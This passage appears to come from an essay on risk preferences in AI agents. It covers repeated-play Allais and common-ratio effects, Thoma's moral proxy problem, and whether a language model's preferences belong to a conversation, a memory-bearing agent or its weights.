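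People respond to repetition less than these figures suggest they should. DeKay, Schley and colleagues (2016), in *The persistence of common-ratio effects in multiple-play decisions*, ran seven studies with 2,391 participants. One pair of choices offered first $60 for certain or an 80 percent chance of $100, and then a 25 percent chance of $60 or a 20 percent chance of $100. Another pair reduced chances of 90 and 45 percent to 2 and 1 percent. Participants learned that their choice would be played once, 10 times or 100 times, and they had to make the same choice for every play.

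Earlier experiments had found that repetition eliminated common-ratio effects. When DeKay and colleagues combined those experiments with their own, the effects under repeated play were still about 50 to 60 percent as large as under single play. In their studies that gave each person both problems, Allais reversals fell under repeated play from 56 to 48 percent on the pair with a sure option, and from 61 to 47 percent on the other pair.

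Not knowing the long-run totals doesn't seem to explain this. In one study with real money, DeKay and colleagues told participants that 100 plays of the sure option would pay 600 cents, while 100 plays of the gamble would pay about 800, with a 90 percent chance of between 730 and 860. Of the 45 participants, 26 still took the sure option. DeKay and colleagues suggest that many people ignored the number of plays because it was the same for both options. A model that has learned human patterns of choice could make the same mistake. In an episode whose context contains a single gamble, the model also has no information that there are others.

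### Whose preferences should the model follow?

The argument from repetition applies to a firm because the firm adds up its gains and losses, but a model's users don't pool theirs. If a thousand users each take the gamble, about 200 will get nothing, and they won't receive a share of the winners' money.

*Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, by Johanna Thoma, discusses a related question that Thoma calls the moral proxy problem. An artificial agent could act for its user, or for someone who controls many such agents at once, such as a designer or regulator. Thoma argues that a designer who looks at all the choices together should want each agent to be neutral about risk, because this almost certainly gives better results in total. An agent that acts for one user should respect that user's caution, or at least let the user choose how cautious it is. Thoma also sees something unfair in holding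 users responsible for choices that make sense only from the designer's position.

A risk-neutral agent would not show the Allais reversal, but an agent should show it if it faithfully represents a user like Allais, who considered the independence axiom and rejected it. The same answers can therefore be a fault in an agent that manages a firm's many contracts and good service to such a user.

The preferences discussed so far belong to the people the model serves. If the model has preferences of its own, it is unclear which entity holds them. Thoma mentions the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer's term "identity design" for deciding where one artificial agent ends and another begins. That decision affects how much consistency one should expect.

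If the preferences belong to a single conversation, only the choices within it need to be consistent. If they belong to an agent with memory, the agent must choose consistently across all episodes that its records connect, such as two that share a plan, but not across unconnected ones. If they belong to the model itself, as a set of dispositions fixed by its weights, its answers to separately presented problems must fit one utility function, apart from noise, and being consistently cautious across tasks is not enough.

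Something that lasts for only one conversation can arguably be a preference, though many people would hesitate to call it one. The best argument for doing so starts from Gustafsson's account of a preference as a disposition to rank options in a certain way if one were to compare them. A model's weights and the text of a conversation together have such dispositions. They determine how likely the model is to choose each option if another gamble comes up, and the resulting ranking can guide a long task and change in response to new arguments. People's preferences also depend on their memories, and we still say that someone has a preference even if she would choose differently after losing her memories.

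The case against is that the conversation may have acquired its ranking by accident. The model in the earlier example drew its first answer at random and always repeated it, so the order of the problems alone decided how many conversations were cautious throughout. A preference should explain the first choice as well as the later ones, and it should do more than repeat an earlier answer.

A researcher could test this by copying a conversation after the first answer and continuing each copy separately, with new gambles and different wording. If the copies' choices fit one utility function, and choices in other conversations consistently fit different ones, it would be reasonable to speak of preferences within a conversation. If the copies soon disagreed, or agreed only when the new gambles resembled the first, repetition would be the better explanation.

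Even a positive result would leave the moral question open. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025), which tests models' preferences through both their statements and their behaviour, treats it as unsettled whether current language models can be better or worse off. A principal would still have a practical problem, because a preference confined to one conversation disappears when the conversation ends, and the model may pay in the next episode to undo what it chose.
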